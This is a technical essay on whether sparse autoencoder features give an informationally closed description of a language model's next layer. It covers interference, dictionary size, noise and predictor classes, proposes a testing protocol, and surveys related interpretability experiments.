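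Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, treat layers as time steps and train each layer's features to predict the next layer's. At each layer, an encoder computes a readout for every feature and keeps the 32 largest. A decoder uses these to predict the next layer's activation, and that layer's encoder extracts features from the prediction. Training reduces the difference between these features and the ones extracted from the real activation. Training starts at the last layer, where the features must reproduce the model's output, and works backwards. Each layer therefore has a fixed target, which rules out the trivial solution of making every feature constant.

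This objective is close to informational closure, but a low error isn't quite the same as closure. Each prediction uses only the features at one position, so it misses what attention brings in from other positions. Some of the remaining error may also come from the form of the predictor, since a better one might predict more from the same features.

### Autoencoder outputs and properties of the input

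The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature, and only one gives a valid Z. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as h = Wf, where f lists the feature values and the columns of W are the feature directions. In this model, a feature can be a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because nobody knows f for a trained network.

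The autoencoder's output is a function of the activation, but a property of the input may not be. For example, if three features have directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, the directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features at strength 1 produces the same activation as an input with none. The list of true features differs between these two inputs, but later computation that depends only on this activation can't distinguish them. The list is therefore not a coarse-graining of the activation, and the data-processing inequality doesn't guarantee that the activation predicts at least as well as the list.

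Treating layers as time steps also makes the test uninformative for properties of the input. A text that is in French at layer 3 is still in French at layer 4, so the property predicts itself perfectly at every layer and has a gap of zero, whatever the network does. The test should therefore use the autoencoder's output. Whether that output corresponds to a property people recognise is a separate question.

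### Large dictionaries can be closed trivially

A dictionary with enough features can pass the test just by identifying each activation. Some of the autoencoders in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) come from the Gemma Scope collection and have about 16,000 features for activations of 2,304 dimensions. Around 100 features are active at a time. There are roughly 2^870 ways to choose 100 features out of 16,000, far more than the roughly 2^30 labels needed to give each of a billion tokens its own. The list of active features could therefore single out nearly every activation in a dataset, even without the features' strengths.

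If the list of features uniquely identifies the activation, someone could look up the activation from the list and run the network from there, so the gap is zero. A list of serial numbers would pass for the same reason. The Hopfield overlaps also keep everything relevant to the future, but they use 24 numbers for 400 neurons, and a short formula computes the forecast from them.

A zero gap for a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence of closure until it is compared with the gaps for other descriptions of the same size. Plotting the gap against the number of features kept also helps, as does using predictors that can't work as lookup tables.

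### Deterministic networks can carry infinite information

If the features keep their strengths as exact real numbers, the gap may not even be finite. Suppose the next value of a feature is

Z′ = Z + 0.1V,

where V is a part of the activation that the description leaves out, independent of Z and normally distributed with variance 1. Anyone who knows Z and V knows Z′ to infinitely many decimal places. Anyone who knows only Z is left with a small error, but correcting it exactly takes infinitely many bits. The gap would still be infinite if we replaced 0.1 with a millionth.

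*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out the same problem for the information between a network's input and its layers. In deterministic networks with functions such as tanh, this information is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains that, on a finite dataset, most networks give every example a different activation. The information is then the logarithm of the number of examples, so 1,024 examples give 10 bits at every such layer. Researchers often get other values by sorting activations into bins, but these values depend on the width of the bins, ranging from nearly zero for very wide bins to nearly 10 bits for very narrow ones.

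One solution is to add noise. If we measure Z′ with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s, the gap in the example becomes

gap = ½ log₂(1 + 0.01/s²).

The gap is 3.3 bits for a noise level of s = 0.01, 0.5 bits for s = 0.1 and 0.007 bits for s = 1. It has no meaning without the noise level, so the choice of s should be justified, for example by setting it to the smallest change in the feature that noticeably affects the model's output.

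Another solution is to make the values discrete. On/off features have finite entropy, so the information in a forecast of them is also finite, even when the activation is continuous. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead studies networks that compute with low-precision numbers. The information can then be computed exactly, and the rounding is part of the network rather than the analyst's choice.

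One can also limit the predictors to a chosen class, such as linear models. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to such a class, and this definition reduces to ordinary mutual information when the class is unlimited. Under a limit, computation can create usable information, just as decrypting a message makes its topic easier to guess, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. A predictor from the features may then do better than one from the full activation, because the autoencoder has already done some of the computation the predictor would need.

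*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by comparing a predictor fitted to a baseline with one fitted to the baseline and the representation together. The paper uses this method to measure what a language model's layers contain about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself. For the second layer of ELMo, an older model, subtracting the score of the word alone from the score of the layer alone gave 0.16 bits. Conditional probing gave 0.20 bits, because it doesn't penalise the layer for losing information that the word already provides. For a closure test, the baseline is the present features, the representation is the full activation, and the quantity to predict is the next features.

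With a limited class of predictors, the gap can be positive even if the features determine everything, because the predictors may be unable to use the information in the form the features provide. This is an advantage for the test, since a list of serial numbers would no longer pass.

### A worked example of interference

We can calculate the gap exactly for the three directions 120 degrees apart. Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. Suppose the third feature is off and the other two are active independently, each with probability 0.1. When active, the first always has strength 1, while the second is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 2.

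The readout of the first feature is the product of its direction with the activation:

readout = (strength of the first) − ½ × (strength of the second).

A unit in the next layer fires if this readout exceeds 0.5.

If the first feature is off, the readout is at most zero and the unit does not fire. If only the first is on, the readout is 1 and the unit fires. If both are on, the unit fires only when the second has a strength below 1, which happens half of the time. An observer who knows which features are on can predict the unit perfectly except when both are on. This happens on 1% of inputs, and the observer is then missing one bit, so the gap averaged over all inputs is 0.01 bits.

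| Description of the present layer | Gap in bits |
|---|---|
| Whether the first feature is on | 0.029 |
| Which of the two features are on | 0.010 |
| Both features with their strengths | 0 |

The unit's firing has an entropy of 0.45 bits, so the on/off description captures 98% of what there is to predict. But on the inputs where interference occurs, its forecast is no better than a coin toss. If the second feature were on whenever the first was, the gap would be 0.1 bits. A test on a dataset where two features rarely occur together can therefore miss a failure that is common in other texts.

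Adding the strengths to the description closes the gap. The interference remains, but the description now includes everything it depends on, as with the Hopfield overlaps. Redefining the first feature as "the readout exceeds 0.5" would also close the gap. This new feature matches the unit exactly, but it is no longer the original property of the input, since it is off on some inputs that have that property.

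Interference may be more common in a large network. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/48 in size. If 100 features with random directions are active at strength 1, each readout picks up interference with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The readout of an inactive feature would then exceed a threshold of 0.5 on about 0.8% of inputs. With 16,000 features, each input would produce roughly 125 false activations, more than the 100 real ones. Trained directions aren't random, and autoencoders can learn higher thresholds, but the calculation still suggests that a real dictionary may have a little interference on every input instead of a lot on a few.

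### Three questions to keep apart

People who say that features explain a network's next layer may mean any of three things.

The description is closed if the whole feature vector at one layer determines the vector at the next. In the example it does, if the vector includes the features' strengths. The rule relating the two vectors can be of any complexity. A next-layer feature could depend on all 16,000 features at the current layer and the description would still be closed.

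**Does a small subset of features determine a given next feature?** People who explain a behaviour with a diagram of a few features and arrows assume that it does. In the example, the first feature alone leaves a gap of 0.029 bits. If there are many small overlaps, the best ten features might leave a large gap even though the full vector leaves none.

**Does a rule that ignores interference predict correctly?** The obvious rule is that the unit fires when the first feature is on. This rule is wrong on 0.5% of all inputs, and on half of those where both features are on, even though the description that includes feature strengths is closed. The errors come from the rule, and a better rule could use the same features.

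A simple rule that always predicts the next features correctly establishes closure, because the next features are then a function of the present ones, but a zero gap doesn't show that any particular rule is right. For example, Kaneko and colleagues multiply each layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder to get a table of how strongly each feature influences each feature in the next layer. They note that the table leaves out the constant terms and the selection of the largest readouts, both of which affect which features become active. One can read the table as a map of possible influences, but its predictions need separate testing.

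Reporting only the share of the information that a rule captures can also mislead. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) splits the information that inputs carry about an output into a part that an additive rule captures and a remainder. In a model neuron with six inputs on two branches, the output depends on whether all three inputs on a branch are active together. A linear version of the rule captured 55.0% of the available information when given the six inputs, 81.3% when given a summary of each branch, and 98.9% when given a single summary of the cell. The rule seemed to improve because the summaries had discarded most of the information it couldn't capture. Dehghani calls this the denominator trap, which can be avoided by also reporting the total information in bits.

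### A protocol

The steps below use layers as time. With tokens as time, one also needs to decide what to do about the next token.

1. **Define the state.** Choose the layer and the positions that make up X. For an MLP, one position is enough. For a whole layer, include every position that attention can reach.
2. **Fix the description.** Train the autoencoders on separate data and then freeze them. Decide whether Z contains strengths or only which features are on. If the next features keep their strengths, choose a noise level or a rounding rule and say why.
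3. **Choose the inputs.** Keep each document entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Add a second test set in which features that overlap are often active together.
4. **Predict from the features.** Fit a predictor of the next features from the present ones, and a second that also uses features from earlier layers.
5. **Predict with the activation.** If X contains every relevant position and the target is discrete, run the network, which makes no errors. The log loss from step 4 is then an upper limit on the gap, apart from sampling error. Otherwise, fit a predictor of the same class to the features and the activation together, and subtract its loss.
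6. **Measure single features as well as the whole vector.** When the network's forecast is certain, the gap for the whole vector is at least as large as the largest gap for a single next feature, and no larger than the sum of all of them.
7. **Reduce the description.** For each next feature, repeat the measurement with the best 1, 10 and 100 present features, chosen on the training set.
8. **Test the simple rule.** Predict the next features from the direct connections alone, without refitting, and count the errors separately where overlapping features are active together.
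9. **Run the baselines.** Repeat everything with random directions, with individual neurons and with principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Keep the same number of active entries in each case. Include an untrained network and the forecast that nothing changes.
10. **Add a common target.** Each description has its own next value, and some are easier to predict than others. Have all of them also predict the same thing, such as the model's probabilities for the next token.
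11. **Swap activations.** Replace an activation with another that has the same or nearly the same features, and check whether the next features change.

Random directions may be harder to beat as a baseline than expected. Shi and colleagues describe work in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Researchers should therefore report the gap together with the bits of self-prediction, and repeat the test with autoencoders trained from different random starts.

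| Outcome | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The gap is near zero for the features and for random directions | Both descriptions are large enough to identify the activation; repeat with fewer features or simpler predictors |
| The gap is near zero and so is self-prediction | The next features are almost constant or look like noise, so closure is trivial |
| The features have a much smaller gap than every baseline and also do better on the common target | The dictionary keeps what the next layer uses, at least on these inputs |
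| On/off features leave a gap and strengths close it | The next layer depends on strengths, possibly through interference |
| The average gap is small but large where overlapping features are active together | The description fails under interference, and the average hides it |
| Features from earlier layers reduce the gap | This layer's autoencoder drops something that an earlier one kept |
| The full vector works but no small subset does | The level may be closed, but a diagram with a few arrows will leave out much of the computation |
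| A small subset works but the simple rule fails | The right features are in the description, and the rule for combining them is wrong |
| The gap is small but both forecasts are poor | X lacks relevant positions, or the predictors are too weak |
| The gap is small but swaps change the next features | The swapped activations are unusual, or the features match too loosely, or the predictors missed something |

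## What experiments on feature descriptions have shown

No published study appears to have measured the closure gap of sparse features in a trained language model. Doing so would require predicting the next layer's features with and without the full activation. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments with other aims. Some bear on whether the whole feature vector determines what happens next, some on whether a small subset does, and some on whether a rule that ignores interference predicts correctly.

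### Predicting the next layer

Kaneko and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Their sparse-to-sparse method trains features to predict the next layer's features. They compared it with seven other methods on eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-2B. Each layer's dictionary had 16 features per dimension, with about 32 active at a time. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they fitted a linear map from one layer's readouts to the next layer's on 100,000 tokens, then measured the share of variance (R²) it predicted on another 10,000. The table averages some of their results over the eight models and converts the last column to bits.

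| Features | Share of connection weight in a feature's five strongest connections | R² for the next layer's readouts | Divergence of the model's output after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.128 |
| Autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.075 |
| Sparse-to-sparse method | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.069 |
| Unrestricted map from one feature list to the next | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.267 |
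| Assumption that the activation doesn't change | – | 0.32 | 0.300 |

An R² of 0.59 provides little evidence about closure, because Kaneko and colleagues used the readouts from before the step that keeps only the 32 largest. With 16 readouts per dimension, the full set generally determines the whole activation, so the linear map had access to everything that the sparse description leaves out. R² therefore measures how predictable the chosen readouts are from the whole activation. By this measure, ordinary autoencoder features are about as predictable as expected from the slow change of the residual stream alone.

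The last column is more useful. Kaneko and colleagues replaced the state after one layer with a version rebuilt from features, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how far the next-token probabilities diverged from the model's original ones. After the replacement, the output depends on the text only through the features, so it is a forecast made from the features. The best possible forecast from the same features would diverge no more than this one, so the divergence is an upper limit on the information that the features leave out about the model's next token. For ordinary autoencoders, the limit is 0.128 bits per token.

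This applies to the whole feature vector and uses the model's output, rather than the next features, as the target. But a low limit is weak evidence, because with dictionaries this large, almost any activation can be identified from its active features.

The first column of numbers is relevant to small subsets. The unrestricted map has the most concentrated connections, yet it predicts no better than assuming that nothing changes. So a diagram in which each feature has a few strong arrows can look simple and still predict poorly.

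Other studies look at how particular features arise. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found that many features pass through from the previous layer and that some are nearly Boolean combinations of earlier ones, such as "A and not B". *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains a feature of the next state by pairing a feature of the residual stream with a feature of the MLP's output, then removes the MLP feature to see whether the next-state feature changes. These results support the claim that a small subset of earlier features is enough to explain the features studied, but a feature with one important cause can also have many minor ones.

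*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits linear maps that predict a later activation from a full earlier activation, then checks the prediction against the real activation along the directions of active features. Comparing this prediction with one made from the sparse features alone would give a rough closure test, if both used the same class of predictors.

### What the dictionaries miss

Dark matter is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues (2024) measured it at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with open dictionaries of different sizes. As Shi and colleagues report, the unexplained share of the variance fitted the curve

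0.186 + 2.708 × (dictionary size)^−0.317.

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features misses 31% of the variance, and one 64 times larger still misses 22%. The constant of 18.6% is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that every dictionary must miss some of the activation. Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activation could predict part of the error, with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary, so the error is not just random noise. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail in the same contexts as smaller ones.

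Reconstruction error differs from a closure gap, though, because the feature list may contain information that the autoencoder doesn't use when it adds up feature directions to rebuild the activation. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested this with a dictionary of 50,000 features at layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, keeping the 250 strongest features and training a second model to predict the reconstruction error from them. Its corrections reduced the error by 23%. The second model had no access to the activation, so everything it recovered was already in the feature description. About 95% of the correction was linear, which suggests that the decoder hadn't made full use of the features. We don't know how much of the remaining error a better predictor could recover.

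The size of the error is also a poor guide to its effect. Claflin found that replacing activations with reconstructions changed the model's output about three times as much as random errors of the same size. Adding the predicted correction lowered the ratio to 2.1. Gurnee had earlier found ratios between 2 and 4.5. The autoencoder's errors therefore lie disproportionately in directions that later layers use.

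Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the vectors that represent concepts into a part built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive, and a remainder. The sensitive part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part between two concepts, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A dictionary could therefore explain over 90% of the variance and still miss most of what determines the answer. Conversely, in work by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for a high-variance direction that had almost no effect after the first position in the text, while one trained on the model's output used two.

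The share that a feature dictionary misses also depends on the text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million features on medical questions, using layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. These dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance on medical text than general-purpose ones, and a linear function could predict less of what they missed. A closure gap measured on general text may therefore be much too low for a specialised subject.

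### Error nodes and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a dictionary that models a computation instead of a state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, and that a cross-layer transcoder also lets a feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

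The transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graphs include error nodes, which add the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones. The attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, stay fixed at their values from the original run. The resulting model therefore matches the original on that prompt by construction. This match isn't evidence of closure, because computing the error nodes requires the full activations, and each new prompt requires new error nodes.

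The amount of influence that passes through the error nodes is relevant to closure. Shi and colleagues report it for an 18-layer model and transcoders with 10 million features in total.

| | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of influence on paths that avoid error nodes from input to output | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Share of influence, counted edge by edge, that doesn't come from error nodes | 0.78 | 0.80 |
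| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The cross-layer version seems much better by the path measure but barely better by the edge measure. Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths are less likely to include an error node, and a rough calculation supports this. If each step in a path avoids error nodes at the rate given by the edge measure, the expected shares are 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and, for the cross-layer version, 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the reported values. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from skipping layers, and how well features account for each step seems to change little.

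These figures concern influence in a linearised graph, so we can't convert them into bits. They also come from testing a particular set of connections between features, so they are evidence about rules more than about the whole feature vector. If the features determined the errors exactly, the vector would be closed even though the graph still had error nodes. What the graphs leave out clearly matters for explaining behaviour. In case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

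Removing the error nodes is a more direct test. Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues (2025) did this for the residual stream, the model's performance suffered severely. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This makes sense because the residual stream carries everything that later layers receive, while removing the error from one MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact. The experiment shows that the decoded features aren't an adequate substitute for the activation, though the same features might be adequate with a better decoder.

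Errors can also build up when several layers run on reconstructions, since each layer receives a state that earlier replacements have already altered. That state may be unlike anything the next dictionary was trained on. The error bound over steps can't be applied to published replacement errors, because it requires the largest error over all states, and the studies report averages over ordinary activations.

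*ReSAE* (2026) reduces this problem by predicting each layer from an earlier one with a linear model and training a dictionary only on what that model fails to predict. Replacing several layers at once was more faithful with these dictionaries than with separately trained ones. The tests covered one set of four layers in Pythia and three sets in Gemma, and the new dictionaries weren't better for every purpose. The result still suggests that features from earlier layers contain information that a single layer's dictionary drops.

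### Random dictionaries and silent features

Most evaluations of sparse autoencoders measure how well they reconstruct activations, how easily people or models can describe the features, whether single features match known concepts, and whether editing features changes the model's answers as intended. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders need learned feature directions to score well. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, mainly at layer 12, and of 131,072 features on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. In one control, every feature direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. Other controls froze the feature directions or the encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate each feature.

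| Score | Best-matching controls | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Match with known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

None of these scores is a closure gap. But if the near-random directions in the controls keep most of the variance, they may also keep most of what the next layer uses. A small gap in a test of the whole vector would then be weak evidence that training had found the right features.

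Shi and colleagues note that the controls still learned their thresholds and any weights that weren't frozen, and that the trained dictionaries led by 3 to 8% when each concept had five features instead of one. They also note that causal-editing scores on Gemma layer 19 and in Llama were near 0.5 for both trained and control dictionaries, so only layer 12 is informative for that score. Makelov and colleagues found that when they could change only a few features, a frozen dictionary was much worse than trained ones at controlling which of two people a model named. Learned directions may therefore matter more for small subsets of features than for the whole vector.

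Korznikov and colleagues also used synthetic activations for which they knew the true features. These had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. For closure, the missing features matter mainly on unusual inputs, where they are active but the average gap is little affected by them.

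A dictionary can also contain the right direction for a feature, but in an entry that never becomes active when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, calls such a match causally inert. Bal trained a small network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of them. Bal then trained dictionaries of 128 directions on the network's activations. In a well-trained dictionary, all 22 features had a close match, but two of those matches were inert. In a badly trained one, 17 of the 22 features had inert matches.

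Some dictionary entries are silent because superposition can place two features on the same line, pointing in opposite directions. If the dictionary has an entry for only one of them, the other feature makes that entry's readout negative, and the entry stays off. Removing the entry then has no effect because it was already zero, but adding its direction with the opposite sign still steers the network. Bal found five such pairs. A feature that can steer a model may therefore be useless for monitoring it.

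Bal also looked for matches to 83 concepts in a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Seven had a match under a looser standard, and one of those seven matches was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert matches could be from under 1% to almost 60%.

An inactive entry doesn't show that the description has lost information, because other entries may carry it. Shi and colleagues give an example in which no information is lost. Suppose one direction represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short". A dictionary can store "short" as the sum of both directions and leave its "starts with S" entry inactive for that word. It still reconstructs every activation perfectly and uses fewer active features, which training rewards. The whole feature vector is then closed, but a rule that uses only the "starts with S" entry fails on "short".

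This happens in real models such as Gemma-2-2B, where an entry for words that start with S did not activate on "short". Removing the entry for "short" lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the model's raw scores), while no other entry had an effect above 0.5. A diagram based only on the "starts with S" entry would therefore omit the entry with the largest effect.

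### Cleaning up interference between layers

The experiments so far give reasons to doubt that simple feature rules are accurate, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that they could be. If features are either on or off, a network can remove interference by thresholding. For example, if interference changes a feature's readout from 0 to 0.2, or from 1 to 0.8, a unit that outputs 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it restores the exact value. The next layer then receives the exact values, so the current on/off features are enough to predict the next ones.

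A network with more features than neurons can't give every feature its own clean-up unit. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed error-correction layers that instead clean up many features while these remain in superposition. With such layers, a network of width d can imitate a sparse Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, over many layers. For d = 2,304, this is around 110,000 features. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

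Whether thresholding works depends heavily on how many features are active. The earlier estimate for 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions assumed 100 active features, and the table extends it to fewer.

| Active features | Typical interference | Expected false activations per input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.21 | about 130 |

Thresholding almost never fails with 20 active features, but it fails on essentially every input with 100. With 20, the error bound over steps limits the chance of any mistake across 26 layers, as in Gemma-2-2B, to about 2%, provided that each layer cleans up and then computes the next features correctly. Published dictionaries often have between 20 and several hundred active features, so we can't tell from the theory alone which case applies.

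Real feature directions aren't random either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, studied the overlaps in 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from MLPs. For F features in d dimensions, the average squared interference in any linear readout, relative to a signal of strength 1, is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum. The published matrices exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%, even with the best linear readout. With the published matrices, it also took 4 to 40 fewer active features than with random directions before at least one feature became impossible to detect reliably with any linear rule with a threshold. These counts assume the worst-case feature strengths, so detection may be easier on typical inputs. For autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model,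 the excess was at most 0.65% in all ten layers compared. The uneven overlaps therefore reflect something the language model learned.

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks and found that interference depended on the training objective. Networks that minimised the fourth power of the error came within 0.02% of the minimum interference, while those that minimised the squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. The fourth power penalises rare large errors much more heavily, and these are the errors that thresholding can't repair. Language models train on neither objective, so it is unclear which result applies better to them.

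Two further problems limit how much clean-up can improve closure. Thresholding restores on/off values, but when features outnumber dimensions, no linear readout can recover all their strengths exactly. If later layers use those strengths, they are still affected by interference. The original interference also stays in the residual stream unless a layer cancels it. One could test for clean-up by adding a small disturbance along an inactive feature's direction and checking whether it shrinks over the following layers while a larger one survives.

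### Neurons, belief states and neuron subsets

Individual neurons are an alternative to sparse features as a higher-level description of a network, but researchers had largely set them aside because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) likewise found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In an earlier comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, autoencoder features scored higher than neurons on matching known concepts and on ease of description.

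These findings concern what neurons represent, and they only suggest that neurons might form a closed level. The full list of neuron activations in an MLP determines the MLP's output exactly, because that output is a fixed linear function of the activations. This part of the test is trivial, since it holds whether or not anyone can interpret the neurons. The test becomes informative when the description drops some neurons, keeps only whether each is on, or replaces each activation with the concept it supposedly represents. In the last case, anything else the neuron does could cause errors.

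Belief states have a closer connection to the theory of closure. Suppose that a hidden Markov model generates a sequence. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can keep a list b of probabilities for the hidden states. After each symbol x, the observer updates it by Bayes' rule:

new b = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x)),

where T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new symbol. If we merge beliefs that give the same forecasts for every future, we get the causal states of the sequence, at least when the observer has seen a long enough past.

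Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences of this kind. For one model with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced it. The activations also distinguished beliefs that gave the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones, as causal states do.

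This is strong evidence that the transformers contain the beliefs, but it only suggests that the beliefs are closed. The update rule makes them closed for an ideal observer of the data. The transformer doesn't have to follow that rule, because attention lets it recompute the belief from the earlier symbols at every step. Its later activations could also depend on details of the text that the belief leaves out. To test this, one could swap activations that have the same belief but come from different texts, and check whether later beliefs and outputs stay the same. Abdullah X's swaps within and between clusters were a coarse version of this experiment. Ordinary language poses an additional problem, because nobody knows its hidden Markov model.

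A further option is to keep some neurons and drop the rest. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, choose which to keep by a measure called mapping entropy. They record only the sign of each neuron's activation, so a layer's state is a pattern φ of plus and minus signs with probability p(φ). Keeping a subset of neurons merges patterns that differ only in the others. To see what this loses, they divide each merged group's probability evenly among its patterns, which gives a new distribution p̄(φ), and compute

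S = Σ p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)].

They then look for the subset with the lowest S.

This measure uses the activations of one layer, and it can be zero when a description is not closed and positive when it is. Suppose a layer has two neurons that behave like independent fair coins. Keeping either one gives S = 0, because dividing the probability evenly between the dropped neuron's two values restores the original distribution. But if the next layer copies the dropped neuron, the description is missing one bit of information about that layer. If the dropped neuron is instead positive 90% of the time and the next layer doesn't use it, S is 0.53 bits, even though the description has lost nothing that helps predict the next layer.

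Mele and colleagues tested mapping entropy on small networks with one hidden layer, including a classifier with 30 hidden neurons and networks trained on handwritten digits. The subsets of neurons it selected predicted the correct class better than random subsets of the same size, especially when few neurons remained. This helps show whether a small subset is enough to predict the output, but a closure test would compare each subset with the full layer. Their smallest network has ten hidden neurons, and so only 1,024 sign patterns. With the 30,000 examples they used, one could estimate by counting how much information about the rounded output each subset leaves out, and check whether subsets with low mapping entropy leave out little.
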